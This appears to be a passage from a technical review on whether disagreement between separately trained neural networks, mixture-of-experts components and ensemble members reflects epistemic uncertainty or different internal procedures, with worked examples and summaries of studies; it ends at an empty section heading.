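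Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object to the formula itself. According to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), they complain, among other things, that the disagreement term is not highest under complete ignorance. It is 0.28 bits if every probability of "plural" from 0 to 1 is equally common among members, but 1 bit if half the members are certain of "plural" and half are certain of the other label. They also complain that the term changes when all predictions shift by the same amount. It is 0.03 bits for two members at 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.11 bits for two at 0.8 and 1.

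The same paper lists a third failing, that moving members further apart around a fixed average need not raise the term. That one seems to be a mistake, since such a move can only lower the mean member entropy and leaves the total unchanged. For the sensitivity to shifts, the paper describes a remedy that measures the variance of each label's probability across members:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - \bar p)^2$$

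The last term is 0.01 for both pairs. Variance avoids that particular objection, but it cannot detect shared ignorance any better than entropy can.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, goes further and proves that the usual definition and the usual measure can contradict each other. In Young's construction, all the uncertainty counts as epistemic under the usual measure, yet no amount of training data reduces it. This might happen in the noun task, for example, if the training texts contained only nouns for which the neighbour rule and the ending rule agree. More texts of the same kind would never settle which rule to apply to "these sheep", but a different kind of text would. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what data someone can collect.

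Young also proves that ensemble disagreement tracks the training procedure rather than the epistemic term. If training reliably leads every member to the same answer, disagreement can fall to zero while real uncertainty remains. When the networks fit their training data exactly, the disagreement is random variation from their starting values, scaled by the training settings. Changing those settings could then change the measured uncertainty without adding information about the task.

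*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) takes a more moderate view, treating the disagreement term as an imperfect estimate of both how much the predictions would sharpen with unlimited data and how much one more label would reveal about the parameters. In its experiments, the term was often a worse estimate of long-run sharpening than total entropy, but it selected more useful examples to label. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes the division into aleatoric and epistemic parts as a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either depending on the model and its inputs.

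Young's criticism matters less for studying internal heterogeneity than for flagging unreliable predictions. Although disagreement caused by random starting values is a poor guide to what the data leave unknown, it is direct evidence that training can produce networks with different predictions. It does not establish that those networks use different procedures, because small variations in a single procedure can change the answer on inputs near a decision boundary.

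## When separately trained networks disagree, do they work differently inside?

Networks trained on the same data with different seeds usually end up with very different parameters, and they give different answers to some inputs. A common explanation is that each seed leads to a different solution basin with its own procedure, and these procedures conflict on some inputs. Experiments support this in particular cases, but it doesn't hold in general. Networks that give the same answers can also compute them differently.

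### Different seeds reach different basins

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained image classifiers from several random starting points and saved each network repeatedly during training. Networks saved from the same run made similar predictions, while the final networks from different runs disagreed much more. The final weights of two runs were also nearly orthogonal, but this alone is weak evidence that the networks work differently inside, because reordering a network's neurons changes its weight vector without changing its predictions.

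Fort and colleagues call each distinct function a "mode", which is not the same as a computational mode. Two networks compute different functions if their outputs differ on any input, even if they use the same procedure with slightly different numbers.

The number of basins also cannot be used to count procedures, because it depends on which paths between networks are considered. On a straight line between the weights of two trained networks, the loss rises in the middle, so they appear to lie in separate basins. But Fort and colleagues also found curved paths between such networks along which accuracy stayed roughly constant while the predictions changed. If these paths are included, the two networks lie in one connected region of low loss that contains many other functions.

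The runs differed most on unfamiliar images. When networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles were shown house numbers, the divergence was 0.384 between independent runs and 0.153 between networks saved from one run. None of the labels fits a house number, so this disagreement shows that training leaves the answers to such images largely undetermined. It does not show that the networks recognise animals in different ways.

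These results explained why deep ensembles work well, and that explanation is still accepted. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg note that methods combining several basins consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates. Whether the basins contain different procedures is a separate question. Studying it requires inputs on which the candidate procedures give different answers.

### Runs that differ in their use of a shortcut

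McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) used such inputs in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On the ordinary test set, MNLI, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

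A network can do well on MNLI by answering that the first sentence implies the second whenever the first contains every word of the second. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Across separately trained copies of a network, accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% for the worst copy, which always answered "implied", to 66.2% for the best, so these two copies disagreed on about two thirds of the pairs. On MNLI, two copies disagreed on only 6.9% of examples on average.

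This is better evidence that the copies use different procedures than a high disagreement rate on ordinary inputs would be, because a specific rule predicts where they should differ. But the copies did not divide neatly into those that used the shortcut and those that didn't. Their accuracy on the swapped sentences averaged 19%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. A copy that scores 30% follows neither the shortcut nor correct grammar consistently. All the copies may have both tendencies, but to different degrees.

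All the copies failed on some of the same cases. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The student was stopped by the doctor" followed by "The student stopped the doctor", no copy scored above 4%, so the copies agreed with each other but were almost always wrong.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, connected these differences to basins. They took pairs of McCoy and colleagues' trained copies and computed the loss at points on the straight line between their weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The height of the barrier between the two is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a straight line between its values at the ends:

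$$\mathrm{BH} = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \big[ L(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2) - \alpha L(\theta_1) - (1-\alpha) L(\theta_2) \big]$$

If both copies have a loss of 0.5 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 0.8, the barrier is at least 0.3. Juneja and colleagues grouped the copies using the largest barrier on any segment of the line between them. They computed the barriers only from the loss on ordinary MNLI examples, but the copies still fell into two clusters that differed in how well they handled the sentences that expose the shortcut. The same method split networks trained to recognise paraphrased questions into groups that differed in how well they coped with changes in word order.

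The larger MNLI cluster did better on the swapped sentences but also relied on a shortcut. Its members tended to assume that a sentence implies every complete clause within it, so they would conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. This rule requires some sensitivity to grammar, whereas the smaller cluster's rule ignores word order, so the two clusters make different mistakes.

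*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes dividing the networks by basin as essentially equivalent to dividing them by performance on the diagnostic sentences. Juneja and colleagues' own results are less clear-cut. Cluster membership explained only part of the variation in accuracy, and networks near the boundary between clusters behaved a little like those on the other side. The clusters also differed in accuracy on ordinary examples. On the paraphrase task, networks near the boundary could still move towards the larger cluster late in training, while those near a cluster's centre became more firmly fixed in it.

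### What recent studies of seeds add

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some runs mostly succeeded and others mostly failed, with few in between. A single procedure that varies in strength could produce a broad spread of accuracies, like that of the BERT copies, but it is harder to explain two separate groups that way.

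Two groups can also be an artefact of scoring. If a network gets each of 40 digits right independently with a probability of 95%, the whole answer is right 13% of the time. At 99% per digit, it is right 67% of the time. Networks that carry out the same procedure with slightly different accuracy could therefore look as if they use different procedures. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by scoring each answer by its worst loss on any single token, which changes smoothly, and the runs still formed two groups.

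They also tested pretrained Qwen2.5 models, reinitialising the last attention layer and the output layer with 80 seeds before training further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, runs of the model with 0.5 billion parameters fell into two groups. One group scored near 0%, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The runs near 0% had not learned to answer in the required format, so the groups differed in whether they had this skill rather than in their method of answering the questions.

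Two runs can also disagree at a given moment because one has learned an internal mechanism that the other will learn later. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Capabilities appeared suddenly, at randomly varying times, when a model learned the attention patterns a task depends on.

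Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked disagreement during training by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between models' next-token predictions. They used five seeds at each of the same five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The table gives approximate training steps.

| Training steps | Disagreement between seeds | What the models were doing |
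|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Roughly constant | Giving all tokens about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Fell sharply | Learning how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rose sharply | Starting to use context |
| After 2,000 | Fell slowly, mainly in larger models | Learning to use longer contexts |

Prediction error fell throughout, so from step 256 to step 2,000 the models all improved while becoming less alike. They apparently began to use context in different ways. The larger models then grew more alike again, faster than the smaller ones did. The smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Predictions converged most for common words and grammatical words such as "the". For rare words, the models disagreed more at the end of training than before it.

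The later convergence is a reason to doubt that large models trained alike use many distinct procedures, at least for ordinary text. But 410 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and similar predictions don't guarantee similar procedures. *PolyPythias* (2025), which describes 45 of the Pythia training runs, reports highly consistent training across seeds, with a few outliers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) examined the internals of one language model trained from four different seeds and found very similar large-scale structure. One part of that structure developed differently in two of the four, for unknown reasons.

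### Same answers from different computations

Even networks that agree perfectly may compute their outputs differently. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two small systems that produce the same outputs with the same probabilities, one with units connected in loops and the other with a signal that passes along a chain. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at the designed delay cannot tell which system it is, however many trials they run. Recording a single interior unit gives 20 to 1 odds on which system it is after about 17 trials. He, Wu and colleagues also proved that every network with loops has a counterpart without loops that behaves identically over any chosen number of steps.

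These constructed pairs show what is possible, but not what training produces. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on modular addition, which is adding as on a clock face, where 10 plus 3 is 1. Their clock had 59 positions, and the networks they compared reached 100% accuracy.

The networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed in most detail first place each number on a circle. In what they call the Clock algorithm, the network then adds the two angles. In the Pizza algorithm, it finds the midpoint between the two positions. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 3 and of 0 and 4 both lie in the direction of 2, while the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs sum to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum.

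The Pizza algorithm has trouble with opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. This weakness shows in the scores that the two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ for inputs $a$ and $b$:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

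The constant $w$ sets how the numbers are arranged around the circle. Both scores are highest at the correct answer, but the Pizza score shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite positions. The network compensates by using several circles with different arrangements, so two inputs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

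For that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Its final answers would all match a Clock network's, but its probabilities might differ, because a Pizza network's confidence depends on the distance between the two inputs.

The two main networks also differed in architecture, with attention fixed in the Pizza network and learned in the Clock network. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of learned attention and found a fairly sharp transition from Pizza to Clock. They report that small changes in settings or starting weights can change which algorithm a network learns. Only about a third of their one-layer networks used circles in the way described here, and the rest used arrangements that the researchers did not fully analyse.

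Two papers from 2025 dispute that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both follow one general plan, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the groups together single out the right one. McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently.

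In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, looking at groups of neurons together instead of one at a time. The first layer of the supposed Clock network had the same disc-shaped arrangement as that of the Pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two attention designs were almost indistinguishable in this respect. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

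The original measurements still separate the two networks. One of them, which measures how similarly the answer's score responds to small changes in each input, gave 99% for the Pizza network and 33% for the Clock network. The dispute is therefore about how large a difference must be to count as a different algorithm. Any count of computational modes depends on a similar choice. Clock and Pizza are two modes if a mode is defined by its detailed operations, but perhaps only one if it is defined by its general plan.

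In trained networks that differed only in their random seed, He and colleagues found internal differences. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find which units carried the answer, the researchers replaced the activity of a set of units with activity from a different sequence and checked whether the output changed to match that sequence. In ten networks, replacing the activity of two units changed the output to match more than 90% of the time. Nineteen networks needed three units to reach that rate, and one needed four.

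They applied the same method to GPT-2-sized language models on sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Models that differed only in seed needed either two or three attention heads to reach the required 95% success rate. But a small change can move a set of heads from just above that threshold to just below it. In one language model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training. A difference in the number of components is therefore weak evidence that two networks use different procedures.

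*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) compared pairs of networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits from identical starting weights. One network in each pair learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned 5–9 first. Both then trained on identical batches of all ten digits. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the two networks reached nearly equal accuracy of at least 97%, but their hidden states still differed by 0.139 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, and they disagreed on 3.1% of predictions. In a smaller experiment, 50,000 further training steps did not remove the difference.

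These differences in hidden states may have little to do with procedure. Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the hidden states of both networks in each pair. With 500 examples per digit, accuracy was practically the same for the two networks. They could be representing the same information in different coordinates and using it in the same way.

Disagreement between runs is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for one network to contain several modes. Noun networks would never disagree if they all learned the same two rules with the same boundary between them. The BERT copies disagree strongly on swapped sentences, but each might rely on a single rule.

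### Disagreement without a second procedure

Suppose that every run uses the same procedure to score an input and answers "yes" if the score is positive, but training adds a small random error to each run's score. If the true score is zero, two runs disagree half the time. If it is two standard deviations of the error above zero, they disagree about 4% of the time. The runs disagree most often on inputs near the decision boundary, even though they all use the same procedure.

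McCoy and colleagues' data contain plausible cases of networks that disagree while using much the same procedure. On each of eight MNLI examples, exactly half of the 100 copies were right. In one, the first sentence says that more than 100 judges, lawyers and dignitaries were present, and the second says that 152 judges and lawyers showed up. McCoy and colleagues suggest that such examples lie close to a boundary that is much the same in every copy. Researchers could test this by excluding inputs on which either network is unsure and seeing whether the disagreement disappears. Confident and opposite answers are harder to explain by small variations in a single procedure.

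Ambiguous inputs have a similar effect, because the training data give no consistent answer and small differences between runs can decide the prediction. Wrong labels in the training data can also increase disagreement if different runs memorise different ones. Wrong labels in the test set don't affect the predictions, so they cannot change how often two networks disagree, but they make the networks look less accurate. All 100 BERT copies failed on 526 of the 9,815 MNLI examples, and McCoy and colleagues think that some of those examples are mislabelled.

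Even the hardware can cause disagreement. Fort and colleagues trained networks several times with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. The networks were identical when trained on TPUs, Google's specialised chips, but made different predictions when trained on graphics processors. Graphics processors can add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding, and training can amplify these tiny differences. Repeating a run with the same seed therefore gives a useful baseline for disagreement. The repeated runs could still produce networks that use different procedures, because an early rounding error could in principle send a run to a different basin, just as a new seed does.

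Fort and colleagues also varied the starting weights and the order of examples separately. Both increased disagreement, but the starting weights had a larger effect. Studies that vary only the order, or that start every run from the same pretrained model, may therefore underestimate how much complete training runs differ.

Differences in accuracy between runs are also easy to overinterpret. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the smaller model's test error was 0.80 percentage points, but the paper estimates that it would be only 0.21 with an unlimited number of test examples. Nearly all of the variance came from which examples were in the test set, so two runs of the smaller model can make different mistakes and still be equally good. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24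 and 2.08, so most of the variance reflected real differences in quality between runs.

### How capacity affects disagreement

A small network cannot learn everything in its training data, and chance can determine which parts it learns. Two runs might then use the same procedure but remember different exceptions, such as irregular plurals. This would fit Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that small models disagree most about rare words. Zhao and colleagues suggest that skills compete for space in small models, so different seeds end up with different skills. With the same 10% share of MMLU questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned the answer format with every seed, while runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups.

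Networks can also agree because they have too little capacity. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, one-layer networks were perfect on the lengths they had trained on, but all seeds failed alike on longer numbers. Disagreement appeared only once the networks were large enough for some of them to succeed.

Capacity also weakens the common argument that an ensemble must contain different solutions because it outperforms its members. An ensemble has more parameters than any one member and may perform better for that reason alone. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues showed in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that a single larger network can match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates and its robustness to unfamiliar data, so these benefits are not evidence that the ensemble's members use different procedures.

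*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) found that training members to disagree can improve ensembles of small networks but tends to harm ensembles of large ones, which suggests that disagreement isn't valuable in itself. One reason for the harm is that accurate networks have little room for useful disagreement. Where every member already gives the right answer, a member can only disagree by being wrong. This is consistent with Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, in which more disagreement lowers the ensemble's error if the average error of the members stays the same.

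### Predicting the error rate from disagreement

Disagreement between networks can sometimes be used to estimate how often a network is wrong, without knowing the correct labels. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the rate at which two training runs disagree on new inputs was close to the test error of a single run. They showed that this follows if the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated, so that, for example, labels chosen by 70% of runs are right 70% of the time.

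To see why, let $q_c$ be the share of runs that choose label $c$ for an input, and let $y$ be the correct label. Two random runs agree with probability $\sum_c q_c^2$, and a random run is right with probability $q_y$. Averaged over inputs, the accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}[q_y] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c q_c\,\mathbb{1}[y=c]\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c q_c^2\Big]$$

The second equality follows from calibration, which lets $q_c$ replace $\mathbb{1}[y=c]$ on average. Expected accuracy therefore equals expected agreement, so expected error equals expected disagreement.

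For example, if 80% of runs label a noun plural and 20% label it singular, two random runs disagree with probability 0.32. If 80% of such nouns really are plural, a random run is also wrong with probability 0.32. But if all of them are plural, a random run is wrong with probability 0.20, so disagreement overestimates the error.

The equality fails for several of the networks described above. The table compares the average error of two networks with how often they disagree.

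| Networks | Average error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| BERT copies on MNLI | About 16% | 6.9% |
| Mutlu's digit networks, after 10,000 shared training steps | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| The same design with upright and rotated digits | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The BERT copies disagree less than half as often as they are wrong, so estimating their error from disagreement alone would make them look far more accurate than they are. They were all right or all wrong on 72% of the examples, and in 7.5% of those cases they were all wrong. A calibrated ensemble would almost never be wrong when all its members agree. These 526 shared failures add 5.4 percentage points to the error and little or nothing to the disagreement.

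Mutlu's networks disagree almost twice as often as they are wrong, which is close to what independent errors would produce. The two networks in each pair learned the tasks in different orders, so they are not the random draws from the same training procedure that Jiang and colleagues' argument requires. The different orders may have left the networks weak on different images.

Calibration concerns how often answers are right, not how the networks produce them. When the equality holds, a rise in disagreement may only mean that the inputs are harder. Researchers who want to use disagreement as evidence of different procedures should therefore compare groups of inputs on which the networks have similar error rates.

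### Language models from different developers

Models from different companies make correlated mistakes, even though they differ in architecture, size and training methods as well as in seed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if mistakes were random. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. Goel and colleagues, who designed the CAPA measure, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

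These comparisons use answers to questions instead of next-token probabilities partly because models from different families divide text into different tokens. Fehlauer and colleagues note that the models' token probabilities are therefore not directly comparable.

Models may give the same wrong answer because they share training data. Most large models learn from much of the same public text, and some also learn from text that other models wrote. If a false statement is common in that text, many models may repeat it, even if one memorised it and another derived it from related false information. A misleading question or a wrong answer key can have the same effect without any shared training data. Shared data can also make models agree when they have learned very little, as when Fehlauer and colleagues' seeds converged on the same token frequencies.

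Low disagreement between models from different developers could mean that the models use the same procedure, that they learned the same facts by different means, or that the questions are easy. Researchers could separate some of these causes by training models of the same design on texts that don't overlap, then comparing their shared errors with those of models trained on the same text. Commercial models are poorly suited to this comparison because their developers seldom disclose the training data in enough detail to measure the overlap.

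## Can disagreement be measured inside a single network?

Deep ensembles take a lot of compute to train and run. Using the parts of one network as the members would take much less, so some researchers treat each expert in an MoE layer as a small ensemble member and measure the spread of the experts' outputs. Whether that makes sense depends on what training required each expert to produce.

### When a gap between experts is not a conflict

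Suppose two experts have routing weights of 0.5 each and output 14 and 6. The weighted sum is 10, which is the correct value. If each expert was trained to give the correct value alone, then one is 4 too high, the other is 4 too low, and they disagree. The Krogh–Vedelsby identity then applies, and the average squared error (16) minus the disagreement (16) equals the combined squared error (0).

If training scored only the sum, the gap of 8 may mean nothing. For outputs $a$ and $b$ and a correct value $y$, the loss is

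$$\left(\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 b - y\right)^2$$

Modern MoE layers are trained on the experts' combined result. If a layer averages two experts' outputs, 14 and 6 give the same loss as 10 and 10, or 100 and −80. The 14 is therefore part of the answer, not a separate estimate of it. Jacobs and colleagues' 1991 system, by contrast, penalised each expert for its own error.

Routing inputs to several different pairs of experts slightly narrows the ways each total could be divided between them. If expert A always ran with expert B, A could add 4 to every output and B could subtract 4 without changing the sum. If A also runs with C, then C has to subtract 4 too, and the sum will be 8 too low whenever B and C run together. This rules out most constant offsets, but many divisions are still possible because experts' outputs vary with the input.

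A good overall fit may reveal little about the individual experts even when each of them makes a complete prediction. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, analysed a statistical model in which each observation comes from one of the active experts, with the routing weights as probabilities. If two experts predict similar values, changes in their functions and weights can partly cancel. The error of the overall prediction shrinks at the same rate with more data however similar the experts are. For $K$ active experts, the upper bound on the error in recovering an individual expert is proportional to

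$$\Delta^{-(2K-2)}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $\Delta$ is the average distance between the two most similar experts. If $\Delta$ halves and everything else stays the same, the bound grows fourfold with two active experts and 16,384-fold with eight. Actual errors may be much smaller, since nobody has proved that the bound is tight.

With one active expert, the bound does not depend on $\Delta$, because there is no other expert to cancel against, but there is also no second output to compare. Researchers could run the experts that the router did not select, but those experts were not trained on similar inputs. If the noun network sent only nouns after "these" to expert 1, that expert's output for "the lens broke" would be an extrapolation that training never corrected. A difference between that output and the selected expert's would resemble the disagreement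 that Fort and colleagues found when they showed house numbers to networks trained on animals and vehicles.

### Experts that each give a full answer

The additive problem does not arise if every expert is a complete model. Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues tested this in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), using networks that label every pixel of a traffic scene. They trained one expert on city streets and another on highways from the A2D2 driving dataset. They then froze both experts and trained a gate that sets the experts' weights for each image. In some versions, they also trained a final layer.

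Each expert outputs a full set of class probabilities, so the entropy split used for ensembles also applies here. Pavlitska and colleagues compared the entropy of the combined prediction, the mutual information (the disagreement term of that split), and expert variance, a new measure that averages the squared difference between each expert's probability and the mixture's.

The gate complicates these measures. The table shows a two-class task in which one expert gives a class a probability of 0.9, the other gives it 0.1, and the gate's weights determine the average.

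| Gate weights | Mixture's probability | Mutual information (bits) | Expert variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.32 |

The experts' predictions are the same in every row. As the gate shifts all its weight to one expert, mutual information falls to zero because the other expert gets no weight. Expert variance doubles because it still weights both experts equally, and the mixture has moved away from one of them. Two measures of "expert disagreement" can therefore move in opposite directions when only the gate changes.

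Pavlitska and colleagues judged the measures by how well they matched actual errors on 1,421 images of ambiguous scenes, a kind absent from the training data. On these images, the mixtures were better calibrated than a single network or an equal-weight average of the two experts on every metric except worst-case error. The entropy of the combined prediction was the most consistent measure, mutual information was less reliable, and expert variance did worst.

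The ranking changed when Pavlitska and colleagues corrupted ordinary test images with noise, blur and other distortions, then scored how well each measure separated correctly labelled patches from wrong ones. With mutual information, the mixture scored 93.2% and the equal-weight average scored 78.0%. With entropy, the two were almost equal, at 79.0% and 79.5%. Expert variance had the lowest overall score, 71.9%, although the researchers describe it as the best of the three measures in their plots across levels of corruption.

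The equal-weight average contains the same two experts as the mixture, so these comparisons mainly show the value of the gate. The experts also trained on different roads. A highway expert may mislabel city streets just because its training data contained few of them, so the experts' disagreement partly measures the difference between their training sets. The entropy of the gate's weights was almost the same for familiar and ambiguous scenes, so it did not help identify unusual scenes.

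A second experiment, on the Cityscapes dataset, more closely resembled a deep ensemble because all the experts learned from the same images but started from different weights. The experts did not specialise, and the mixtures lost their advantage. Mixtures of two, five and ten experts scored between 0.627 and 0.635 for the overlap between predicted and true regions, compared with 0.639 to 0.640 for equal-weight ensembles. The mixtures were also slightly worse calibrated overall.

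In *Courtroom Analogy*, Yoon and Kim (2026) build a single network with one expert per class. Each expert gives a complete answer in the form of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. They prove that the uncertainty about those class probabilities splits into a part within experts and a part between them. It can come from an expert whose own distribution is wide, or from several experts whose distributions are fairly narrow but centered on different class probabilities.

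However, the disagreement is partly built in. All the experts share the same evidence $\alpha$, a list of positive numbers with one entry per class, and expert $k$ adds an extra amount $\tau_k$ to its own class. If there are two classes, each extra amount is 4 and the shared evidence is (2, 2), the two experts give class 1 average probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If the shared evidence is (200, 200) instead, the averages are 0.505 and 0.495. The gap depends on the size of the shared evidence relative to the extra amounts, and one network computes both from the same features. A large gap can be a useful warning, but it does not show that the network has found two ways to classify the image.

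### Members that share most of their weights

BatchEnsemble is a design that produces several complete predictions from one network. Each layer has a shared weight matrix $W$, and member $i$ uses

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

where $r_i$ and $s_i$ are two learned lists of numbers and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. In effect, the member rescales the rows and columns of the shared matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 1,008,000.

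*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such members differ. It compares BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble and with MC dropout, which runs one network several times with different neurons switched off at random. The comparison uses a standard image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between members' predictions, averaged over five seeds.

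| Method | Accuracy | Disagreement, ordinary photographs | Disagreement, heavily corrupted photographs | Disagreement, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | – | – | – |
| MC dropout | 93.6% | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

The BatchEnsemble members hardly disagreed, even on images of house numbers, where no answer was right. Their accuracy and calibration were close to those of a single network. In a smaller test with four members on handwritten digits, the members' weights had a cosine similarity of about 1, and they almost always chose the same label. Members with such similar weights are unlikely to be using different procedures.

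Zamyatin and colleagues point out that BatchEnsemble can reach only a tiny fraction of the weight combinations open to separate networks. That limit alone does not explain the result, because one member could set half of its row factors to zero and another could zero the other half, and the two would then use entirely different neurons. Training did not produce such diversity here, although the design allows it. In earlier work, larger BatchEnsemble networks trained for longer did better, and Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to scale. That work did not report how much the members disagreed, so its better accuracy may have come from the larger networks rather than from greater disagreement.

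### Several routers over one set of experts

Routers can be ensemble members too. Veselý and Jitaru trained several routers jointly with one set of experts and averaged the routers' proposed weights. They compare the predictions that the routers lead to, not the weights themselves. If $\hat y^{(l)}$ is the network's prediction using only router $l$, and $\hat y$ is the prediction using the average of all $L$ routers' weights, then

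$$\ell(\hat y, y) = \frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L} \ell(\hat y^{(l)}, y) - \frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L} d(\hat y, \hat y^{(l)})$$

For numerical predictions, both the loss $\ell$ and the disagreement $d$ are squared differences. For classification, the loss is cross-entropy, the disagreement is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the network combines its experts' predictions with a weighted geometric mean.

In the example with outputs of 14 and 6, a router with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gives a prediction of 12, and one with the weights reversed gives 8. The average of the two predictions is 10. Each router alone has a squared error of 4, the disagreement is 4, and the final error is zero. Both 12 and 8 are predictions of the whole network, so they can be meaningfully compared even if 14 and 6 are only parts of a sum. If both experts output 10, the routers' weights would still differ, but both predictions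 would be 10 and the disagreement would be zero.

Veselý and Jitaru tested small networks on two image tasks (CIFAR-10 and house numbers) and two numerical ones (bicycle rentals and energy production). Adding routers lowered the error on three of the four tasks by up to about 10%, with little gain beyond roughly 16 routers. On house numbers, one router was about 20% better than fixed equal weights, but adding more brought no consistent gain.

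Ordinary averaging would produce this levelling off. By the earlier formula for ensemble size, $(L-1)/L$, sixteen routers would already achieve 94% of the largest possible gain. The disagreement also grows as routers are added, while each router's average accuracy stays about the same. This growth does not by itself show that the routers become more varied, because by the same formula, measured disagreement would nearly double between 2 and 32 routers even if they did not.

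Veselý and Jitaru also rewarded routers for disagreeing with each other. Across 100 randomly chosen set-ups per task, this made individual routers more diverse but less accurate, and the two effects mostly cancelled out. Rewarding routers for choosing experts that disagree improved average performance by about 5% on three tasks, mainly because the experts became more accurate. More disagreement in one part of a network therefore did not reliably improve the whole network.

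### Uncertainty about which experts to use

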